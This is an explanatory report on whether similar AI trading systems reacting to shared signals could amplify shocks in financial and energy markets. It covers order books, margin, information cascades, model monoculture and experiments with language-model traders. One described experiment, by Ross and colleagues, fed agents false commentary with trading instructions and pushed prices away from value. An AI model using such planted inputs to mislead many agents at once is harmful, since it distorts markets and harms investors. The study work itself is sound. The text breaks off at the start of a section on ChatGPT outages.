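# Correlated AI behaviour and the amplification of shocks in energy and financial markets

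## Markets, automated decision systems and the claim under examination

Software handles much of the activity in financial and energy markets. It places and cancels orders for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, cuts a fund's holdings when risk rises, trades fuel, and decides when a battery in an electricity market should charge. A *decision system* is any software that chooses or carries out trades or operating decisions, from a single fixed rule to an AI agent with wide discretion.

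Thousands of firms run such systems, and each firm tests its own. Regulators worry about many of the systems reacting in the same way at the same moment. Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that AI agents which "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" could enlarge price swings in a market already under stress. Judging that warning requires knowing how orders move prices, what the systems are, and how widely firms use them.

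### How an order book sets a price

Most shares trade through an order book, the exchange's list of the prices at which people will currently buy and sell. Suppose buyers are bidding for 200 of a company's shares at $50.00, 300 at $49.95 and 500 at $49.80, while the lowest asking price is $50.02. No trade happens until somebody accepts a price on the other side. The price on a news screen is usually the price of the last trade.

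A fund orders the sale of 1,000 shares at once, at whatever price it can get. The exchange matches the order with the highest bid first, then works down: 200 shares sell at $50.00, 300 at $49.95 and the last 500 at $49.80. The fund receives an average of $49.885 a share, and the last trade is 20 cents below the best bid at the start. That fall is the order's *price impact*. The company's prospects have not changed, so neither has the share's *fundamental value*, which is what it is worth given the company's future income. But other traders cannot be sure of that, and some will lower their bids in case the seller knows something they don't.

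*Liquidity* is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. In the example, the waiting bids provide it. If each bid had been half the size, the same order would have used up all of them with 500 shares still to sell, and the fund would have needed buyers below $49.80. Large investors therefore split big orders into small pieces and sell them slowly, which gives new bids time to arrive.

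Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same thing at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) names Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu among those that do this by algorithm across many markets. A market maker's main risk is a stale quote. If bad news arrives before it lowers its bid, a faster trader will sell to it at the old price and leave it with the loss. Market makers protect themselves by changing or cancelling quotes very quickly, which means they can withdraw the liquidity that a seller sees on the screen.

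### Borrowing, margin and an oil contract

An investor who puts up $50,000 and borrows another $50,000 can hold $100,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the investor loses $10,000, or 20% of the money put up. Lenders protect themselves by requiring *margin*, a deposit of cash or other collateral against losses. When prices move against the position, the lender may issue a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral. An investor who cannot meet the call has to sell, or the lender sells instead, and neither can wait for a good price.

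Margin matters even more in futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something on a later date at a price set now. The standard American crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels. Suppose a refinery buys one June contract in March at $70 a barrel and an oil producer sells it. The refinery has protected itself against a rise in the price and the producer against a fall. Neither hands over $70,000 in March. Each deposits margin, perhaps $6,000, with a clearing house, the institution that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees the trade.

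The clearing house moves each day's gain or loss between the accounts in cash. If June oil drops to $67, the refinery's account loses $3,000. That is about 4% of the oil's value but half the deposit, so a margin call may follow. The refinery will in effect get the money back in June, when it can buy its crude more cheaply, but the cash is due now. A hedge fund with no use for crude can take either side of the contract for the same deposit and exit before June by making the opposite trade.

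### Three kinds of decision system

The oldest automated decision systems follow fixed rules. Markets Media's *Finance to Increase Machine Learning Use*, an account of a survey of financial firms, describes them as algorithms whose programmer decides in advance what the software will do in each state of the world. A rule might split a large order in proportion to the day's usual trading volume, or buy a share on one exchange and sell it at a higher price on another. Volatility targeting is another such rule, which cuts holdings when measured price swings grow and restores them when the swings shrink.

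Such systems often use machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without a programmer specifying them, to make forecasts. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review from a standards body led by market firms, gives the example of an execution algorithm with AI models that predict price and volume. Ordinary code still splits, times and places the orders. This kind of system applies a fixed rule to a learned input, and FMSB's members cite such inputs more often than any other use of AI in trading.

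Other systems learn the decision itself by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Foucault and colleagues describe how this would work for an investor dividing money between a risky asset and a safe one. The algorithm starts by trying different allocations in different states, where a state might combine the portfolio's current value with recent returns. It records each allocation's average result in each state. Over time it experiments less and increasingly picks the allocation with the best record. Nobody tells it how returns behave, but its designers choose what counts as success and which facts it can take into account, and these choices shape much of what it learns.

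Banks already use this method to execute large orders, as Royal Bank of Canada does with its Aiden system. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes self-learning models that speed up or slow down an order as liquidity and volatility change. It also describes market makers that use such models to forecast short-term prices and order flow.

The newest kind is the *language-model agent*, a decision system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It can read a headline or a company filing, reason about it in words, and act through tools such as a connection to a broker. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these agents, describes three ways they differ from the software that firms are used to supervising. First, no one has written down the logic of an agent's decisions.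 Second, the same inputs can produce different decisions. Third, if a firm rents the model, the vendor can update it, so the version now trading may not be the one the firm tested.

Large firms mostly use language models for more modest tasks. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses them to turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a signal of market sentiment. The models are too slow to use close to the order book, so the dealer keeps them several steps away from any quote or trade.

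Goldstein (2026) identifies autonomy, the capacity of AI agents to make their own decisions, as the feature that separates AI from earlier financial technology. By that standard, a learned forecast that feeds a fixed rule is closer to the earlier technology, even if it is marketed as AI. This distinction is important for interpreting adoption figures, which often blur it.

### What the adoption figures count

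The often quoted claim that machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States seems to rest on a figure for all algorithmic trading, with or without AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) make the claim in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin. They extend it to other major markets and cite Foucault and colleagues as the source. The chart in Foucault and colleagues that matches the number shows the market share of algorithmic trading, using Goldman Sachs data that stop in 2016. Foucault and colleagues also caution that most of the evidence on how algorithmic trading affects markets dates from before the algorithms contained AI tools.

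The figure therefore almost certainly refers to algorithmic trading of any kind, about a decade ago. Other estimates for automated trading in general are similar. Foucault, in *High-frequency trading*, attributes around two-thirds of share transactions to high-frequency traders. These traders place orders very rapidly, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) treats as a subset of algorithmic trading. AFM (2023) put algorithmic trading at 74% of transactions in Dutch markets. Machine learning may now be involved in 60% or more of American share volume, but the cited chart cannot establish this.

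Even a reliable figure for trading volume would not show whether a person or an algorithm decided to trade. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) gives the example of a person who decides to buy General Electric shares and calls a broker, after which an algorithm carries out the purchase. Hedge funds whose models also make the decision managed $932 billion at the time, about 1.3% of the world's investable shares. That figure is old and excludes derivatives, currencies and bonds, but the gap between 1.3% and 60–70% gives some idea of how much depends on whether the definition covers all trades executed by algorithms or only those that algorithms also choose.

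Better evidence on machine learning comes from AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* (2023), which examined four large Dutch firms that trade with their own money. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for heavily traded instruments, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. This range covers algorithms at four firms and does not measure machine learning's share of market volume. The models typically used hundreds or thousands of features of the order book to predict the next price, and the prediction then triggered the trading algorithm.

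Many investment managers use AI, but they rely on it less. In a 2024 survey of 150 asset-management employees by the consultancy Mercer, reported by Foucault and colleagues, 48% said their institution used machine learning and 26% said it used generative AI, which produces text and other content. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 53% of 323 surveyed institutions used AI or planned to within a year. The share was 75% among large managers and proprietary traders. Most of that use was data analysis and information processing. In France, *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), by the market regulator AMF, drew on 100 responses and found that use had grown steadily for several years.

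Autonomous trading is much rarer. In February 2026 FMSB reported that AI in wholesale trading did not operate with full autonomy and that, as far as it understood, generative AI was not being used directly for trading. In April the AFM called fully autonomous trading by AI agents "not widespread". Breeden said in June that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. These are not three independent confirmations, because Breeden relied on the FMSB review, and FMSB based its observations on discussions with its members and published no counts. In November, Ren and colleagues wrote that language-model agents were placing orders, "some with real money". Some of this activity takes place in live public contests, which a review of wholesale firms might miss. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects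 supervised assistants and tightly limited execution tools to remain the norm in the near term.

Anand and colleagues say that retail investors, people who trade their own savings, increasingly turn to language models for financial advice. They cite a study of generative AI use among Italian households and another that draws on account-level trading records, but they give no percentage, so the trend is clearer than its size. The AFM likewise describes retail investors who treat chatbot answers as a substitute for regulated advice. This advice leads to an order only if the investor acts on it. Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend a portfolio based on a client's goals and tolerance for risk. Some also execute the trades, according to Foucault and colleagues, which connects them more directly to the market.

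### The claim in six premises

FMSB lists synchronised AI trading among forward-looking risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain. The AFM treats similar models and shared data sources as a structural weakness of markets. Both descriptions and Breeden's warning rest on an argument. Its full version, which includes energy, needs six premises.

1. Many of the decision systems active in a market are similar, because their owners train them on the same data, set them the same goals or rent the same underlying model.
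2. These systems receive *shared signals*: a price, a volatility estimate or a headline reaches many of them at about the same time.
3. Their orders then lean the same way, so that sales pile up on sales instead of meeting purchases.
4. The combined orders move prices, and the price change triggers more orders in the same direction. This loop is *feedback*.
5. The shock crosses between energy and finance. A jump in the price of gas might force a fund to sell shares, or a fall in shares might force it out of oil futures.
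6. All this happens faster than exchanges, regulators and grid operators can recognise it and step in.

None of the six premises strictly requires AI, since a crowd of identical fixed rules could satisfy them all. AI changes how likely each premise is to hold, and could make it more or less likely. The full claim requires all six to be true, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the claim only about a 26% chance. Weaker versions of the claim need fewer premises. A sell-off can do serious harm without spreading beyond the stock market, and a crash that an exchange halts after ten minutes can still ruin people who had to sell before the halt.

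## What it means for decisions to be correlated

The argument requires many decision systems to tend to act the same way at the same time. *Correlation* measures how closely their decisions move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in direction and proportion). It is negative when one system tends to buy as another sells. Correlation does not show why trades move together, and whether it is a concern depends largely on the cause.

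Suppose a thousand agents, each working for a different fund, hold oil futures at $70 a barrel. A news service reports that a large exporter will raise its output, and within a minute all thousand agents sell.

If the report is true, the extra supply may make oil worth only $66. The agents then all have *the same true information*, and each would have sold even if it had been the only one in the market. Their selling lowers the price to $66, where it stays. If fewer agents had sold, later buyers would have overpaid.

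Now suppose that the news service mistranslated a speech and the exporter has no such plan. The agents send the same orders and the price falls by the same $4, but oil is still worth $70, so the agents have all made *the same error*. The price recovers once better-informed traders buy, but that is too late for any fund that had to sell at $66 to meet a margin call. During the first minute, nobody could tell from the trades alone which of the two cases this was.

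*Copying*, or herding, requires far fewer agents to have read the report. Perhaps ten act on it and the other 990 sell because they see selling. The 990 are right only if the report happens to be true; otherwise they repeat the mistake of the first ten. In *collusion*, sellers coordinate to profit at other traders' expense. For example, funds that have already bet on a fall might agree to sell together on the next negative headline, whether or not it is true. Trading software may also learn to coordinate by trial and error, without any agreement between its owners.

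Researchers have often failed to separate these causes. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for treating clusters of similar trades as herding, when a common reaction to a public announcement would produce the same clusters. Changing what the agents can see gives better evidence. If they still sell when they cannot observe one another, copying does not explain the selling. If the price rebounds after the report is corrected, the agents probably shared an error.

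In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shared error among language-model agents trading one asset in a simulated market. Each round, they showed every agent the same eight comments, all falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With mixed, harmless commentary, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards the asset's true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68%, 54% and 42% for the three models tested, in markets where language-model agents had replaced all the random traders. The test was severe, because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate and there was no better-informed trader to bet against the agents. It still shows that agents that usually correct a price can together push it away from the true value.

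### Copying when each copier is rational

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that copying others can be the best choice for each individual and still lead the group to the wrong decision. In an *information cascade*, people do best to follow those who decided before them, regardless of their own information.

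In an oil version of the model, each agent owns one barrel, worth either $60 or $70 with equal probability, and can sell it to a refiner for a fixed $65. Each agent has a private reading of the barrel's value, good or bad, which is right 70% of the time. The agents decide one after another, and each sees what earlier agents did but not their readings.

1. The first agent follows its own reading. A bad one lowers its estimate of the value to $63, so it sells.
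2. The second agent can work out what the first one's reading was. If its own is also bad, it sells. If its own is good, the two cancel out, the estimate returns to $65, and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the third agent has seen two sales. The first certainly came from a bad reading and the second probably did. Even with a good reading of its own, the third agent's estimate is only about $64.30, so it sells.
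4. The third agent would have sold either way, so its sale tells the fourth agent nothing new. The fourth is in the same position and sells too, as does everyone after it.

If each agent's reading is right 70% of the time, there is a 79% chance that a cascade of selling or holding has begun after two agents have decided, and after ten it is almost certain. The agents settle on the right choice about 75% of the time. One agent acting alone would be right 70% of the time, so the other 999 readings add very little. If the agents could see each other's readings, they would almost always make the right choice.

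Cascades are also fragile. Participants know that a cascade rests on very little evidence, so a single new public fact can reverse it. A crowd that sold together in a cascade may stop as abruptly as it started.

The refiner example produces a cascade largely because the price is fixed, and real markets do not have a fixed price. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which the price moves with each trade. In the basic version, cascades do not form, because the price already reflects the earlier trades and copying them is no longer profitable. Suppose two sales reveal two bad readings and the market price drops accordingly to about $61.55. A third agent with a good reading now estimates the value at $63 and buys.

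The review also lists exceptions. Cascades can return when traders have their own reasons to value an asset differently, as may happen with assets that rarely change hands. They can also return when owners choose when to trade, since uninformed owners may wait for news and then act together. In some models without strict cascades, traders still follow the market against their initial assessment. Cipriani and Guarino fitted one such model to New York Stock Exchange data and found evidence of this behaviour. Even so, strict cascades seem less likely in oil futures than in decisions where no price adjusts as people act, such as whether to keep lending to a troubled fuel trader.

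Evidence on whether language-model agents herd is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. They also cite a study in which models copied analysts' ratings they were shown. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see running totals of earlier recommendations, runaway cascades followed, and the agents were generally far more prone to herding than people. But the experiment had no equivalent of a market price, which rises with demand and so discourages further buying.

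### Why a large crowd may not average out

A market can absorb a thousand independent decisions fairly easily because most of the buying and selling cancels out. Correlation between the decisions, whatever its cause, limits how much cancels out.

Let N agents each choose a trade, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. Each agent's trade has variance s², the usual measure of how widely it swings around its normal level, and any two agents' trades have correlation r. The variance of the sum of all the trades has two ingredients. Every agent contributes its own variance, which gives N terms of s². Every agent also paired with every other contributes a covariance of r·s², and there are N(N − 1) such terms. Averaging means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

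Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second does not contain N. With a positive correlation, one can picture each decision as a part specific to that agent plus a part common to all the agents. As more decisions are averaged, the specific parts increasingly cancel, but averaging leaves the common part unchanged. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor for the worst losses of a group of agents that share one model, and adding more agents does not lower it.

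The *effective number of independent decision-makers* expresses this as a head count. It is the number of unrelated agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual group:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)·r]

For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the effective number of independent agents is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. The variance of the average is about 301 times what it would be with independent agents, and the typical swing, which is the square root of the variance, is about 17 times as large. If each agent's trade typically swings by one oil contract, the combined order typically swings by about 32 contracts in one direction or the other when the agents are independent, and by about 548 when they are correlated.

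Increasing the number of agents to a million would hardly help, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33 when the correlation r is 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes 1,000 agents equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents that manage people's savings. One provider accounts for about 80% of chatbot use, and at that concentration the agents' views vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise the number only to about 3.5, because different companies' models also produce correlated views. These figures are based on general chatbot use, which may be a poor guide to each provider's share of managed savings.

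The effective number is a limited measure of danger because it can be the same for a correct common reaction as for a common mistake. In the true-report case, the large combined order is just how the price comes to reflect the news. Ross and colleagues therefore remove the part of each agent's trade that responds to the gap between price and true value, and measure correlation in what remains. The danger also depends on which decisions correlate. In Kohli's simulations, shared views mostly moved money from one asset to another, while market-wide selling came from automated rules that cut risk.

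### A more accurate algorithm that lowers total welfare

Model monoculture is the reliance of many users on the same model or a few similar ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that it can do harm even when the shared model is better than every alternative and nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm, which gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

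Suppose the algorithm mistakenly puts an excellent candidate third. If both firms use it, they hire its top two and neither gets that person. A separate evaluator at the second firm might have caught the mistake.

The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. Both firms would do better if they both used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival that hires first leaves better candidates behind. When the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total value of the people hired is still lower than it would be with two human evaluators.

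The result depends on two conditions. A firm choosing second must do better with a fresh ranking than with an equally accurate one that its rival has already used, and it must do better when the rival is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but in another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In one example with three candidates the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

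*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that firms choosing selfishly achieve at least half the best possible total value, provided that no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than wrongly. Under these conditions a near-total loss is impossible, but losses can still be substantial.

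The hiring model is only an analogy for trading, because it has no prices, borrowed money or forced sales. It still exposes a gap in how firms test their systems. A fund that compares a rented model with its own will correctly find that the rented one forecasts better, but the comparison won't show what happens when its competitors rent the same model.

### Different forecasts, same blind spot

Even a test across many firms could miss the problem if it compared only their forecasts. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) divides a forecasting model into two stages. The first turns raw market data into a set of features, called the representation, and the second weighs those features to produce a forecast. *Representation homogeneity* is similarity between models in the first stage.

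Suppose three models forecast the oil price. Models A and B both use the recent price trend and the level of inventories, but weigh them differently. Model C also uses tanker traffic. If a shipping lane closes, C forecasts a jump in the price, while A and B both miss it because none of their inputs register the closure. From a year of forecasts without such a closure, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the three models are equally different from one another, because tanker traffic barely changes on most days and A may disagree with B as often as with C.

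Qiu and Han show that the average gap between two models' forecasts cannot exceed a limit with two parts, one that grows with the difference in their weights and one that grows with the difference in their features. As the features converge, only differences in the weights can make the forecasts differ. The choice of days to average over also matters, because a correlation measured mostly on quiet days is little guide to the rare days when a common mistake would do the most damage. Among 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective number of about 20 independent agents, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.1.

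The idea that shared features lead to market crashes is still a hypothesis. Qiu and Han propose a sensible experiment with two groups of agents. Forecasts would differ by the same average amount within each group, but one group would have more similar features. Both groups would trade in a calm market and then face large shocks. Qiu and Han expect the group with more similar features to sell together more, but their draft reports no results.

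A shared blind spot also does not have to cause selling straight away. Models A and B do nothing when the shipping lane closes, so the price at first stays too low. Trouble may come later, when other traders push the price up far enough for the trend feature in both models to register the rise. Funds using A or B to bet on cheaper oil would then all try to close their positions by buying at once.

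## Whether AI traders decide alike

Researchers can look for shared blind spots by giving different models the same market situation and comparing their decisions. Ross and colleagues did this with seven language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each model chose a trade in the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

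The researchers subtracted each model's usual response to the gap between price and value, then measured the correlation in what remained across the 64 scenarios. Suppose two models both tend to buy 20 shares when a share is $10 too cheap. In one scenario the share is that cheap but has been falling, and one model buys only 12 shares and the other 14, leaving remainders of −8 and −6.

The remainders were correlated, and more strongly for more capable models. Among the 21 pairs of the seven models, correlation was higher in pairs that scored well on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and in pairs that ranked high on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A regression on capability and shared maker accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, and just under half when it was measured by Chatbot Arena.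 Having the same maker made no detectable difference, so a fund that replaces one leading vendor with another may gain little independence.

The correlation was also large, at almost 0.5 on average. The variance formula implies this figure because averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance of the remainders only from 0.021 to 0.010. Any number of these models is therefore equivalent to at most about two independent decision-makers.

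The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than the evidence for the correlation itself. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model shifts six data points, and a test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty of the link. Weaker models' answers may also vary more at random, which would lower their correlation with those of other models. However, Ross and colleagues cite similar findings from outside finance. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, and Goel and colleagues found that such agreement increases with capability.

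The remainder, the part of a model's decision that mispricing does not explain, includes the model's reactions to the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Some of those reactions may be sound. The panel test therefore shows that the models lean the same way for reasons other than mispricing, but it cannot show that they are mistaken.

### Better prices, until the commentary is false

Ross and colleagues tested how such agents affect the price in a simulated market with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales. The researchers gradually replaced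 random traders with agents that all used one model, and ran each setting five times.

Every increase in the agents' share brought the price closer to value. With agents alone, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, produced the most accurate price because it traded most aggressively whenever it detected a gap.

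This is evidence that similar agents can steady a market, but the design made the task easy by showing agents an estimated value. An agent that sees a price of 100 and an estimated value of 120 only has to buy. In a real market, traders have to estimate the value themselves, and different models might make the same error in doing so.

The false-commentary test targeted that estimate. The pricing error rose with the share of agents reading the false comments. In markets made up only of agents, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, who could not read the comments. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to show that capability was the reason.

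Volatility also rose with the agents' share, even when the commentary was harmless. Part of that rise may reflect more accurate pricing, since an accurate price has to jump when value jumps.

The five-to-sevenfold figure is a poor forecast for real markets. The test was severe, and it used only three runs per setting, a single asset and a price that responds mechanically to orders.

### Agents that ignore the crowd

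In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether AI traders copy one another. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 financial professionals with language models.

Participants trade an asset that starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each participant sees all earlier trades and receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, participants state what they would do in either case. A participant who would buy whether the signal is good or bad is ignoring it, and is herding if most earlier trades were purchases.

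In one version, everyone knows that some traders have information about the asset. The price then fully reflects the earlier trades, and a trader always does best to follow their own signal. In the other version, such information exists only 15% of the time. Informed traders know when it does, but the market maker who sets the price does not and therefore adjusts it too slowly. After a run of purchases the asset is still underpriced, so buying can be profitable even for a trader with a bad signal.

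| Share of decisions that followed the private signal | Information certain | Information uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Average of the four models | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |

On average, the models followed their signals far more than the professionals did. But in the first version of the experiment, two of the four models followed them less than the professionals did, mostly because they traded on one signal and stayed out of the market on the other. The professionals herded in only about 5% of their decisions in the first version and 6% in the second, and the models never herded. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

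The models' explanations show that they did not herd because they failed to account for earlier trades. In one session the price stood at about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 and chose to sell. That would have been correct if nobody had traded yet, but given the earlier purchases, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, and the model should have bought. Following the crowd was the more profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions in this version, but they never did so. The 97% therefore includes a mistake that all four models made.

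Hansen and Lee then added guidance on how to maximise profit. The agents now herded in 47% of decisions and followed their own signals in only 19%. Their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. Herding also seems to have reinforced itself, because once agents followed earlier trades, herding became the best choice in 82% of decisions. The economists treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do before letting a model trade. If they are right, the reluctance to herd seen in off-the-shelf models may not carry over to the versions that firms use.

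The models also shared a weakness in how they responded to the colour of labels. When green marked a good signal and red a bad one, they followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the share fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what the signals implied. A trading firm is unlikely to label good news red, but the result shows that an irrelevant feature of the input can mislead many agents at once.

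None of these variations put the market under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show in a mathematical model that if agents defer to one another more in a crisis, their actions become correlated even without a common outside shock. Whether real agents defer more in a crisis is an open question.

### One signal or a thousand

Hansen and Lee's agents rarely copied other traders, while the agents in the false-commentary test made the same mistake as one another. These results are compatible because the two experiments distributed information differently.

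Suppose 1,000 agents never copy one another, and each follows a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 700 agents trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one, so the majority is almost always right. If the agents all follow the same signal, they are all right 70% of the time and all wrong the other 30%, even though each agent is as accurate as before and still copies no one.

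Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, while Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same commentary. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied. That would require trading agents to have private information. An agent at a fund that sends analysts to visit suppliers may have some, but one that reads the same news service as its competitors has very little.

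Better models may also give private information less weight. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same anonymous company data. Only a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings figure varied. Across 50 cases that included past market returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate. A plausible reason is that a model that can infer more from public data gains less from a private estimate. The effect is small and was measured in forecasts, not trades, but if it continued with later models, it would reduce the independence that Hansen and Lee found.

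### The same model with different instructions

Agents that share a model and a news feed can still trade differently if their owners want different things. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book and told language-model agents in plain words what kind of trader to be, and the agents stuck to their roles. Some were value investors, who buy what looks cheap. Others were momentum traders, who buy what has been rising, or market makers.

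In one recorded decision, an agent playing a speculator expected a dividend of $1.40 a year and an interest rate of 5%. It divided the dividend by the rate to value the share at $28, saw a price of $29 and offered 1,000 shares for sale at $29.50. Any competent agent with the same two numbers would reach $28, but one instructed to follow momentum might still buy at $29 if the price had been climbing. Agents that agree on a share's value can therefore trade differently because their owners gave them different instructions.

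But Lopez-Lira's agents also followed their instructions when doing so lost money. A human momentum trader who keeps losing may give up or change strategy, which over time removes some of the selling from a falling market. An agent that treats its instruction as fixed will keep following it until somebody changes it. Lopez-Lira warns that if many agents use similar models, they may respond alike to particular market conditions and amplify instability. Researchers can study this possibility in the simulation, but the warning is a conjecture about real markets.

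Firms could also use different models, but this gives less protection than the number of models suggests. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) set up markets with five agents from each of three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When they added explanation to a plain statement about layoffs, the share of occasions on which Mistral agents traded rose from 14% to 75%. Mistral's share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the combined orders changed from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

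Although the three models were equally common in the market, one of them did most of the trading after that announcement. For an announcement about a share issue, the wording again changed which models traded, but their reactions offset one another and net sales fell only from 29 to 26. In a later test with six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from one model to another. The models are small and the markets artificial, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over, but in any market, agents that don't trade add nothing to the diversity of orders.

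Markets can be volatile even when AI traders behave differently from one another. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 language models in experimental asset markets and found that they behaved very differently, which is evidence against treating AI traders as a single type. Markets with a mix of models could still swing widely without any outside shock, and profitable agents sometimes increased the volatility.

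### Eight models forecast the same prices

A direct comparison of forecasts seems to show much closer agreement than the trading experiments did. In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine shares and two index funds. The prompts gave an earlier price and four economic figures, such as inflation and unemployment, and asked for the price a day, a week, a month, a quarter or a year later.

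The median correlation across all the tests was positive for every pair of models. The lowest average for any pair was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral, and the median for DeepSeek and GPT was 1.0. The models' forecasts were most alike one day ahead, when even Claude, the model least like the others, had median correlations with them above 0.82. For forecasts a month ahead, Claude's median correlations were below 0.1. Using models from different countries did not remove the correlation.

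McClellan concludes that if one model predicts a rise, all of them generally will, which could trigger simultaneous purchases. The data do not support so strong a claim. Every model received the same earlier price, and the published formula for correlation uses predicted values rather than predicted changes. Two models that repeated the earlier price would therefore have a correlation close to 1 without predicting any change. This may explain much of the agreement in the one-day predictions, since prices seldom move far in a day. Each time frame also had only five periods, which makes any single correlation unreliable.

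The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether similar forecasts reflect a shared insight or a shared error. Traders with the same forecast may also place different orders. For example, two funds that both expect a 1% rise may act differently if one already owns as many shares as its rules allow.

### When ChatGPT goes down

An unexpected outage of an AI tool offers a way to test whether AI makes people or firms in real markets trade more alike, because it removes the tool from everyone at once for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Simulations cannot establish this, and neither can comparing AI users with non-users, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

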